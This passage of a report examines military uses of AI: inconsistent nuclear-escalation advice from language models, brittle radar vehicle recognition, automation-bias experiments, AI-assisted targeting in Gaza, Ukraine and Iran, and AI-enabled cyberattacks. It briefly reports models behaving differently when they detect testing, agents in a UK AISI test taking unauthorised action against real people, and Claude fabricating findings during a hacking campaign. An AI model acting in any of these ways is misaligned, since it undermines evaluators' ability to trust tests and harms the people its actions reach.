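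Inconsistency also makes testing much harder. If a model gives a dangerous recommendation with probability r each time someone asks a certain question, the chance that n separate tests all miss it is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

If r, the chance that a single run produces the problematic answer, is one in five, one test misses it 80 per cent of the time and five tests all miss it 33 per cent of the time. A tester would need 14 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, or 299 runs if r is one in a hundred. These figures are for one question, worded one way, about one country, and a real crisis won't match any question on the tester's list.

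Part of the variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Jensen and colleagues set it at 1, which allows a good deal of randomness, and shuffled the order of the options each time. A lower temperature would probably make the answers agree more often, but it wouldn't make them better, and it could hide a problem by making the model give the same arbitrary answer every time. Gemini, for example, was the most consistent model on the escalation questions and the most likely to recommend no escalation, but it was also the most likely to recommend a nuclear strike.

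The models' answers also changed with the details of the question. Averaged over the models, the nuclear options came up in 31 per cent of answers when the model was advising North Korea and 10 per cent when it was advising the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic strike raised DeepSeek's rate by eight percentage points, which is harder to defend. Restraint on one subject didn't carry over to others. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it turned down arms-control cooperation more often than five of the other seven.

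The benchmark's main gap is that it has no human answers for comparison. Admirals and diplomats disagree with each other, and the same admiral might answer the same question differently if asked on five different days. Jensen and colleagues left people out because experts disagree so much that a fair comparison would need a wide range of them. That's understandable, but it means the 43 per cent figure is evidence that models are inconsistent, not that they are less consistent than the people they would advise.

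Multiple choice also leaves out much of what a real adviser might suggest, such as asking for more information or consulting an ally. When the team added "None of the above" to a sample of the questions, the models chose it in 19 per cent of the escalation answers, though most of the alternatives they proposed were close to an option already on the list. AI companies have since replaced most of the models in all three experiments, so these percentages can't be assumed to apply to current ones. The need to question a model more than once, and in more than one way, is more likely to still apply than the percentages are.

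### Recognising a vehicle in an unfamiliar place

Weapons that find their own targets mostly rely on a different kind of software, which sorts images into categories such as "tank" or "lorry". Experiments from 2026 measured how brittle this software can be.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested neural networks on radar images, which armies value because radar works at night and through cloud. Researchers have compared their systems on the same public set of images of ten military vehicles for more than 25 years, and modern networks identify about 99 per cent of them correctly. Shaya blacked out the middle of every image, removing the vehicle and leaving only a thin frame of ground. A network trained on images like these still named the missing vehicle correctly 73 per cent of the time, when guessing would have scored 10 per cent. So a near-perfect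 score on this test doesn't show that a network has learned to recognise vehicles, because it may have learned a good deal about the ground around them.

A newer set of images covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in several landscapes. Shaya trained a network on two simple landscapes, sandstone and bare soil, and it identified 96.8 per cent of the vehicles in other images from the same places. In factory, urban and woodland scenes, which were not in its training data, it identified 22.8 per cent. Hiding the background raised this to 30.8 per cent, so the background caused some of the errors, but most of the drop had another cause.

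The network was also less accurate when the radar's angle was further from those in the training images. It got 57 per cent right on average when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, and 26 per cent when it was 45 degrees away. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles didn't help.

The most worrying result for targeting came from gaps in the training images. Shaya trained the network on images of most vehicles, but not all, at the angle used in the test. Accuracy on the missing vehicles was 9 per cent, compared with 22 per cent when the network had no images of any vehicle at that angle. It mostly mistook them for vehicles it had seen from that angle. An army will usually have more pictures of some vehicles than others, so adding images of the familiar ones could make the software worse at recognising the rest.

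A weapon in service wouldn't necessarily do this badly, because telling 40 civilian models apart is harder than telling a tank from a bus, and an army would train on more than two landscapes. But a developer who tested only on images from the original places would have had no warning of the drop from 96.8 to 22.8, however many images the test contained. That's a reason to be unimpressed by totals such as the 800,000 frames behind the Cheongeom missile's software. A larger model doesn't automatically solve the problem either. One pretrained on about 180,000 radar images matched the ordinary network on the standard tests but relied slightly more on the background.

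Results from a real war are less consistent. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested an off-the-shelf model on 289 images of military vehicles from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. The model classified 81 per cent of the images correctly in one video, 88 per cent in another and 45 per cent in the third. The sample is small and the model had not been trained for the task, but its accuracy varied widely even within one war.

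Testing can't completely solve this problem. Alblas and colleagues explain that the possible inputs to a vision system are essentially unlimited, so testers can only check a finite sample. They propose making that sample more informative by using a second AI model to group the test images by shared features, such as snow or furniture, and describe each group in words. Testers can then see where the errors cluster without looking through thousands of pictures. The method worked fairly well on photographs of dogs, where it identified disturbances the team had added on purpose. On military vehicles its descriptions overlapped, and the team doesn't think it is ready to work without people.

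The second International AI Safety Report (2026), a review of general-purpose AI chaired by Yoshua Bengio, reached a similar view of the wider technology. It described AI performance as "jagged", meaning that the same systems can win gold medals in mathematics and fail at some seemingly simple tasks. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy, the report found that no combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely. It also warned that AI agents, which act with less supervision, leave people less time to step in.

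The report also found that some models can tell whether they are in a test or in real use and behave differently as a result, which affects how to interpret all of these tests. Payne's and Touchent's scenarios were plainly games, and a model might be more or less cautious in a crisis that looked real. Testers can try to make their scenarios more convincing, but they can't be sure they have succeeded.

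### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

If a machine can't be perfectly reliable, the usual answer is to have a person check its work. The protection this gives depends on how well people check.

People make two opposite mistakes with automated advice. Automation bias is trusting a machine too much. It can lead people to do nothing because no alarm went off, like a radar operator who stops watching the sky, or to act on bad advice, like an analyst who approves a target because the software flagged it even though the photograph shows a school bus. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement, even when the machine has the better record. Someone who avoids both errors is well calibrated, which means their trust in a system matches how often it is right.

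Better machines can make automation bias worse. Lyell and Coiera (2016), in *Automation Bias and Verification Complexity*, reviewed earlier studies and found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This makes sense, because it is hard to stay alert for rare mistakes. In an invented example, software gets 10 targets in 100 wrong and the officer checking them catches half, so 5 get through. Engineers then cut the software's errors to 5 in 100, but the officer, who now sees fewer mistakes, relaxes and catches only one in ten. On average, 4.5 wrong targets in 100 still get through, so nearly all of the improvement is lost.

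The largest experiment on this in a military setting is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Each person judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or the enemy's from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten real ones, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft sometimes hidden.

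After answering, people usually received a recommendation, which the researchers described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers also said whether the source had been extensively tested or was still being tested. Half of the recommendations were wrong. People could then keep or change their answer, and the researchers mainly measured how often they changed it. For comparison, one version included no recommendations.

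Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, people with a little background relied on it too much, and the most experienced were better calibrated. A short introductory course could therefore leave a soldier more likely to over-trust a machine than no course. People were also more likely to change their minds when the researchers described the source of advice as well tested.

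### Cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were also aged 25 or under and had been to university. They measured automation bias by counting how often people switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in the easier rounds, where anyone could check the answer by eye.

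After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, an estimated 18.2 per cent of the public and 8.3 per cent of the cadets followed the AI when it was wrong. The uncertainty ranges are wide (15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public and 4.4 to 12.1 for the cadets) but don't overlap. As a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, good or bad, the figures were 9.0 per cent for the public and 3.9 per cent for the cadets.

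Other evidence also suggests that the cadets were better calibrated. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested source as for one still in testing, whether the source was an AI or a person, while the comparable members of the public hardly distinguished between the two levels of testing. The cadets were also more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits and more worried about its dangers. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public agreed.

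Kahn and colleagues report similar rates of algorithm aversion in the two groups, with the public rejecting correct AI advice in 45.1 per cent of trials and the cadets in 44.4 per cent. They conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias.

The figures for aversion are probably too high. The number of trials in the calculation (1,592 for the public) is about what one would expect if it included every easier round with AI advice, even when the advice matched the person's first answer. Half of the advice was correct, so a rate of 45 per cent of all trials would mean that people rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. It's much more likely that a large share of them were already right and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer. The same problem probably makes the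 automation-bias rates too low, because bad advice can't mislead someone who was already wrong.

It's also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues think military education and familiarity with AI played a part, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task itself, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right against 52 per cent for the public, which is barely better than chance. The researchers adjusted for this, but an adjustment may not capture everything that comes with skill. The cadets were all at one American academy, and fewer than half of those invited took part. They took the survey in 2025, whereas the public took it in 2022, when AI was much less familiar.

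Even with these doubts, the experiment is evidence against the claim that people will inevitably rubber-stamp whatever a machine proposes, since most people in both groups didn't follow the wrong advice. But 8 per cent may not be good enough. If the same rate applied to an officer reviewing real targets, the officer would approve about one wrong proposal in twelve because the machine recommended it, not counting the mistakes the officer would make alone.

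### Iran Air Flight 655

Distrusting a machine can also kill people. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case of algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement. The system's recorded data also showed the plane climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending.

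P. W. Singer, in *Wired for War* (2009), instead describes the case as one of too much trust, in which the computer had labelled the plane an assumed enemy and nobody in the crew was willing to challenge it. Both accounts can be partly right, because Aegis gives its operators many pieces of information at once, and the crew could have trusted a misleading label while ignoring accurate data about the plane's height. This makes the case an awkward example for anyone designing human control, because training people to be more or less sceptical of the machine would not have been much help to a crew who needed to know which part of the display to believe.

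The Vincennes case also shows that requiring human approval isn't a safeguard in itself, since people made the decision to fire. Supporters of autonomous weapons can reasonably point to this, but it doesn't show that the ship would have done better without its crew, because the same system had produced both the label and the data.

### What would carry over to a real command

The experiments share several weaknesses. The crises were invented, nobody died from a wrong decision, and the models and cadets chose from a short list of options. The cadets had no experience of command. They worked under time pressure, but only for a few seconds at a time in a survey that took about 12 minutes, unlike an operator on a long shift with a queue of targets and a superior pressing for speed.

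People probably did better on the aircraft task than they would in practice, because they had to give their own answer before seeing the machine's. An officer reviewing a list of proposed targets usually starts with the machine's answer and has to find a reason to disagree. Requiring an independent judgement first might be one of the easier ways to reduce automation bias, though it would lose some of the speed that armies buy the software for.

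The results would apply better to real commands if researchers tested systems as armies use them. Jensen and colleagues note that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the basic version they tested, and they recommend evaluating each one separately. They also want experts to answer the same scenarios and researchers to study whether a model's advice changes people's decisions. The effect on decisions matters most for governance, because a model that recommends nuclear threats in a fifth of its answers could do less harm than a milder one if officers ignore the first and follow the second.

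Kahn and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with sergeants, officers from other services and mid-career personnel, and studying teams as well as individuals. Teams matter because an officer's own calibration may make little difference if standing orders require accepting any target above a certain score. The over-trust then comes from headquarters, and training the officer won't fix it.

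Armies could also measure how well their officers catch a machine's mistakes. Airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into the X-ray scans of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and shows how many they miss. In exercises, an army could put deliberately wrong targets into the queue and count how many its officers reject. This doesn't need any advance in AI, and it would let armies define "human control" by a measurable pass mark instead of by who presses the button. It would be too dangerous with live weapons unless something reliably stopped the false targets from reaching them. Armies rarely publish results of this kind, so most of what outsiders know about how officers treat a machine's advice comes from reporting on actual wars.

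## What the wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran show

Outsiders know about AI in combat mainly from officials who are proud of their systems and soldiers who talk to journalists anonymously, and neither group is neutral. Satellite images, missile fragments and lists of the dead are firmer evidence, but they show what a strike hit, not why anyone chose that target. The evidence from Israel's war in Gaza, Russia's war in Ukraine and the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is therefore uneven, and some of the best-known figures are among the least certain.

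### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The Israeli military has been fairly open about the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), a system that recommends buildings and other structures to attack. In November 2023 the military said on its website that the system was helping it produce targets quickly, and that it wanted the system's recommendations to match completely what a human analyst would identify. Aviv Kochavi, who led the armed forces until January 2023, had already told an Israeli newspaper that a machine of this kind generated 100 targets a day during the eleven-day war of 2021, and that Israel attacked half of them. Before that, he said, the military might have found 50 targets in Gaza in a year. A named commander's boast is decent evidence of the pace, but not of how many targets were right.

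Lavender scores people instead of buildings, and the facts about it are harder to establish. The best-known account, by Yuval Abraham, was published in April 2024 by the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, and draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They told Abraham that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army approved wide use of the list about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked several hundred names by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the person was a man, because Hamas has no women in its armed wing.

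A 10 per cent error rate on a list of 37,000 would mean that Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The true number could be different even if the officers remembered the rate correctly. For example, if the staff checked 300 names, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 13 per cent because of chance alone, which is roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The number also depends on who counts as a Hamas operative. Some of Abraham's sources said that when the army defined the term more loosely, the system began to bring up police officers and civil defence workers.

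The 90 per cent figure is the share of people on Lavender's list who were correctly identified as militants, and the software may have been much more accurate than that across the whole population. Gaza had about 2.2 million people, so Lavender had to misjudge only about one in 600 to put 3,700 wrong names on the list. If it had misjudged one in 300 and still found the same real militants, the list would have held 7,400 wrong names out of 40,700, or 18 per cent. In any system that searches a large population for a small group, a small rise in the error rate can make the list much less accurate.

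At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Checking that a target is a man would reveal that a militant had passed his phone to his wife, but not that he had passed it to his brother. Nobody outside the Israeli military knows how many of the wrongly marked people it attacked.

The military denied the central claim. It said that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. That rule could exist and the officers' account could still be true, because officers may spend only 20 seconds on the required examination.

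Later reporting conflicts with part of Abraham's account. In December 2024 the Washington Post reported that the army had originally required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, and that it cut this to one when the war started. Requiring one is a weak safeguard, but a stronger one than a quick check of the target's sex. A soldier also told the newspaper that some troops attacked people without any corroboration, so practice probably varied between units. The Guardian published a similar story on the same day as +972, which made the claims look better confirmed than they were, because both stories relied on the same six interviews.

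Abraham's sources also said that early in the war the army would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant. The military denied this too. If the sources were right, this policy may have led to more civilian deaths than the software's mistakes did. Under that policy, the army would still have bombed the family homes of junior militants even if Lavender had been perfectly accurate, because people had decided how many civilian deaths to accept for each one.

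### Drones that finish the attack themselves

The pressure towards autonomy is much easier to see in Ukraine. Both armies fly huge numbers of small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target while watching live video. The radio link is weakest at the end of the flight, when the pilot needs it most, because hills and buildings block the signal as the drone drops towards a vehicle, and the vehicle may carry a jammer. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the British think tank RUSI, reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. Jakub Jajcay, a former volunteer who flew them, wrote later that year that 43 per cent of his team's sorties hit their intended targets. He put the rate at 20 to 30 per cent when he included missions the team had to turn down because of weather, faults or interference.

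"Last mile" guidance helps drones reach their targets despite jamming. The pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen, and a small computer on the drone then follows that patch of the image and steers towards it, even if the pilot loses the video feed. Ukrainian suppliers include TAF Drones, The Fourth Law and NORDA Dynamics. In 2025 the American-German company Auterion said it would deliver 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine under a Pentagon contract.

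Kateryna Bondar, in a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported that autonomous guidance raised the share of successful drone attacks from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. At those rates, an army needs on average fewer than one and a half drones for each hit, instead of five to ten. The higher rate is probably overstated, because it comes largely from people who build or use the systems, nobody has published a controlled trial, and crews may save the autonomous drones for clear days and easy targets. But even half that improvement would greatly help an army that loses most of its drones to jamming.

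These modules mostly don't meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, because the pilot chooses the particular vehicle to attack. Drones that search for their own targets meet the definition, but the evidence for them is weaker. The Ukrainian firm Saker told New Scientist in 2023 that its Scout drone had carried out a small number of attacks without a human operator. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service took apart a Russian drone called the V2U and reported that it could find and select targets with the help of a commercial Nvidia computer. The service may be biased because Russia is its enemy, and the drone's parts are evidence of what it might be able to do but don't establish how often it has selected its own targets.

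The Ukrainian raid on Russian airbases in June 2025 falls between these cases. Ukraine's security service said that drones which lost their signal switched to AI and continued along a planned route to the bombers. People had chosen the airbases and the type of aircraft. Much of the autonomy in this war may be a fallback of this kind, which outside observers could not distinguish from ordinary piloting.

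Jamming doesn't make autonomy inevitable. Russia and Ukraine also fly drones connected to their pilots by a thin fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't block, so the pilot stays in control until impact. The cable is only a partial substitute for autonomy because it adds weight, limits range and sometimes snags or breaks. Still, it means a rule requiring a live link between pilot and drone would not leave an army helpless against jamming, which could help negotiators.

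Such a rule would be hard to enforce, though, because an army could break it with software that could let the same number of drones hit several times as many targets. Soldiers who are losing would be under enormous pressure to switch that software on.

Keeping a pilot in charge doesn't guarantee restraint either. A United Nations commission of inquiry concluded in May 2025 that Russian drone operators had deliberately attacked civilians along the river in the Kherson region, killing nearly 150 people, and that the attacks were crimes against humanity. The operators could see on live video whom they were chasing, so their attacks would have satisfied any rule that required only human control.

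### Maven and the pace of strikes in Iran

American use of AI in Iran was closer to the Israeli pattern than to the Ukrainian one, in that software helped people choose targets and people approved the strikes. The main system was the Maven Smart System, made by the American data company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how it works. Maven merges radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. A commander can ask for a list of radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers and rank them by importance. Maven then suggests which unit is best placed to attack, from which direction and with which munition, and the commander can order the strike by clicking on the screen. After the strike, Maven can go through the damage reports and draw up a new list within minutes.

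Maven has included Anthropic's Claude since late 2024, although Anthropic has since fallen out with the Pentagon over permitted uses. Klare says the combined system can generate and rank target lists. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role for the language model itself, scanning and summarising documents. In that role, Claude's mistakes would be less direct but could still cause harm, because an officer may never open a document that the summary makes sound unimportant.

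American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, or more than one every 86 seconds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The White House counted over 13,000 in the first 38 days, or roughly one every four minutes. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, found that the opening days involved more targets than the start of other recent American or Israeli campaigns, including the one in Gaza, according to The New Indian Express' *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*.

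These are rates of attack. They don't reveal how long anyone spent on each target, because staff had prepared many of them long before the war. A better guide to the time for review is a goal that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps set itself while it was developing its use of Maven. Emelia Probasco, in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported that the corps wanted to make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour. It hoped to do this with about 20 people, compared with the roughly 2,000 who staffed a targeting cell during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Twenty people have 72,000 seconds of working time between them in an hour, so

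(20 × 3,600) ÷ 1,000 = 72 seconds.

Each decision therefore gets 72 seconds of one person's time, or 36 seconds from each person if two have to check it. This is an average, and the corps counted decisions to reject a target as well as decisions to attack. If 800 of the 1,000 were obvious rejections that took ten seconds each, the other 200 would get more than five minutes each. That might be enough to confirm that a target is a tank, but it is unlikely to be enough to find out whether a building has changed hands since someone last described it.

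The goal came from an army corps, and nobody has shown that the headquarters running the Iran campaign followed it. But officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry into the Minab strike told Bloomberg that, before the attack on Iran, much of the preparation of target lists took several minutes with Maven instead of the hours it used to take.

### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, stood next to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. The school and the base shared a compound in 2013. By 2016, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), satellite images showed a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. An image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls beside a football pitch.

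An American intelligence analyst noticed the change as early as 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. An American official told the Associated Press that US military records had marked the building as a school years before the strike, according to Outlook India's *US Strike On Iran School In Minab*. The Pentagon also keeps a "no-strike list" of civilian sites. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon office that discussed updating the list, said that everyone there knew it was out of date and that the work stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth shrank the office, the Daily Herald reported.

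Much of the intelligence on the Iran war's first targets was more than ten years old. Analysts updated the records of mobile and more dangerous targets first, which is sensible if time is short, and left fixed sites such as the one in Minab largely unverified, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). The databases contained warnings that some records were old and needed review. Three people told CNN that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway, and two of them said the reason was "expediency" (Straight Arrow News, *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*).

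The site then went into Maven with its old label as a Revolutionary Guard facility and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some staff at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, assumed that Maven would flag stale or inconsistent information, the officials told Bloomberg. They couldn't explain where this expectation came from.

A review by specialists in civilian harm might also have helped. They had routinely reviewed planned strikes in recent years, though no rule required it. Hegseth had cut their numbers across the Pentagon by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team reportedly fell from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site. A Central Command spokesman denied that only one person was doing this work but gave no other number.

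On the morning of 28 February, the teachers heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and phoned parents to collect their children. One father collected his son, set off for the supermarket and heard the explosions about ten minutes later. Officials told Bloomberg that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school and its grounds, but the Associated Press could not establish how many had hit the building.

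Reported deaths from the strike on the Iranian school range from 156 to 182. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* puts the total between 157 and 168, with 157 of the dead identified by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under and 26 members of the school's staff. Amnesty International counted 156. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* gives the highest figure, 182, which matches an Iranian state media report of 168 children and 14 teachers. Other accounts say the state media's figure of 168 covers everyone who died, so part of the gap may come from counting the teachers twice. Airwars' list of names is the most reliable of these counts, and it is a minimum.

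### Whose mistake was it?

In the first weeks, the people who knew most about American targeting tended to blame human error rather than AI. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the strike, and officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. A week later, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, said that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, while the Minab base would have been on a list that Central Command had compiled over decades and military lawyers reviewed. They said human reviewers should have looked at it again in the day or two before the strike. The reviewers could have sent any anomaly to computer-vision software that compares satellite images over time, and even an internet search would have turned up the school.

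This argument is fairly strong. Someone put the wrong label on the building, or failed to remove it, before Maven existed in its present form. The argument also suggests that more AI, used differently, might have prevented the strike, because software can compare old and new satellite images of thousands of fenced compounds without the boredom that can make people miss changes.

The reply is that the software compounded the labeling error. The legal scholar Natali Gbele argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) that targeting software influences what people think they still need to check, because it filters, selects and presents information. An old error in a neglected database may do no harm for years, but it looks like a conclusion once a system combines it with thousands of other records and presents it as a ranked recommendation. Gbele concludes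 that the duty to verify a target should include checking the software that produced it.

The later reporting partly supports that reply, since the Pentagon's own investigators described an over-reliance on Maven. Palantir answered that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts confirmed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but added that staff often come to believe things about such tools that the contract doesn't promise.

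The two main leaks differ on whether staff were warned about old information. Bloomberg reported that they wrongly expected the software to warn them, while CNN reported that warnings existed and commanders overrode them. The warnings may have stayed in the databases and never reached the people working in Maven, or different people may have made different mistakes. If nobody saw a warning, better software could help. Palantir has reportedly since given Maven the ability to recheck intelligence and flag inconsistencies, which has already caught some anomalies. If commanders saw the warnings and went ahead anyway, they would probably have overridden another one too.

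A rule that forbids a strike until someone has resolved the warning would deal with both possibilities and needs no new technology. It would have taken time on a day when the White House wanted an overwhelming assault, and commanders would presumably resist it for that reason.

### An investigation without a published report

The law already required much of this, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded that the United States had plainly failed to take all feasible precautions. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) considered AI unlikely to be the primary cause, but added that platforms like Maven can flag the age of data and prompt further checks. If planners used such a platform without setting it up properly, that would itself breach the duty to take precautions. In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable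 grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reported. The mission's findings are not binding.

By early December 2026, the Pentagon had not published its own report on the school strike in Iran, though officials had been describing it as nearly complete since at least September. In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that they planned to hold it back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completing it, but the Pentagon would decide when it is complete. President Trump has said he doesn't think the United States carried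 out the strike.

In 2015 an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Truthout's *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5* recalls that President Obama apologised, an inquiry led to administrative punishments for 16 service members, and the United States paid the families, though survivors found the sums insulting. Philosophers worry that a responsibility gap opens when a machine makes the choice. In Minab people made the choices, yet nine months later no one had publicly answered for them.

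### The missing comparison

None of this shows that AI made the Minab strike more likely. A similar chain of errors occurred without AI in May 1999, when an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war over Kosovo and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency, but its maps were old and its databases did not show that the embassy had moved. An intelligence officer had doubts about the target, but the attack went ahead.

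Researchers can't tell whether AI makes such errors more or less common, because they don't know the share of wrong targets with or without it in similar wars. One notorious mistake among 13,000 targets doesn't give an error rate, since investigators have examined only a few of the strikes, mostly ones that killed many people. The number of targets matters as well as the error rate. If 1% of the 13,000 targets were wrong, the campaign would have hit 130 wrong places in 38 days, while a slower campaign with twice the error rate but a quarter of the targets would have hit 65.

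The share of proposed targets that reviewers rejected is probably the most useful figure for judging human control, but armies keep it secret. If officers in Gaza or at Central Command regularly rejected one proposal in five, they were exercising real judgment, even if they worked quickly. If they rejected one in a thousand, either the software was extremely accurate or the review was a formality, and a government would need to test its officers with known errors to find out which.

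## Cyberattacks and biological weapons: tests, incidents and the safeguards in place

Armies keep their error rates secret, but outsiders know a fair amount about how hackers use AI. The companies that run the models can see how customers use them, and some publish what they find. Governments also test the strongest models. Some of this evidence comes from companies with products to sell, which is a reason to read it with care.

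### An espionage campaign seen by the supplier

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign against about thirty organisations that the company detected in September of that year. The targets included technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a handful of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to use it, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and giving permission. That is longer than the 72 seconds per decision that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was aiming for.

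The model's errors gave the victims some protection. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results. More accurate models will remove this obstacle.

Anthropic named no victims. It inferred Claude's share of the work mostly from the number and speed of the requests, and it couldn't see what the hackers did with other software. Even if Claude did a large share of the work, it didn't necessarily supply a large share of the skill, since the campaign relied mostly on ordinary security tools that anyone can download. The campaign wasn't an isolated case, though. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists a later Anthropic misuse report, from September 2026, with 37 labels of the kind the company gives to the groups it tracks. Some of that increase may come from Anthropic looking harder.

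An unreliable model can also cause harm when its users have no hostile purpose. On 28 July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine test of how models could be misused. It had given AI agents open internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

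### What the cyber tests measure

AISI tests models on short tasks that each need a particular skill, and on whole attacks against simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how Anthropic's model, announced on 7 April 2026, did much better on such attacks than earlier models. AISI reported that a newer version of the model later completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and a second range, which no earlier model had completed, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

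Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, since equally good ones could easily score six and three by luck. It matters more that both could finish. The ranges have no security staff fighting back and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a success is probably better evidence that a model could break into a small firm with nobody on duty at night than into a well-defended bank. The improvement between two versions of the same model is also a problem for any rule that has officials check a model only once, before release.

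AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete 80 per cent of the time. It measures length by how long an expert would need to do the task. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the length by nearly three and the faster one by nearly six. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, though AISI couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump.

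### Help with biology

Nobody can ethically test whether a model would help someone make a real biological weapon, so researchers test parts of the problem with harmless substitutes. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. Anthropic ran a similar comparison before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and plans written with the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as those written without. The company couldn't rule out that the model would seriously help a would-be attacker, so it switched on stricter protections.

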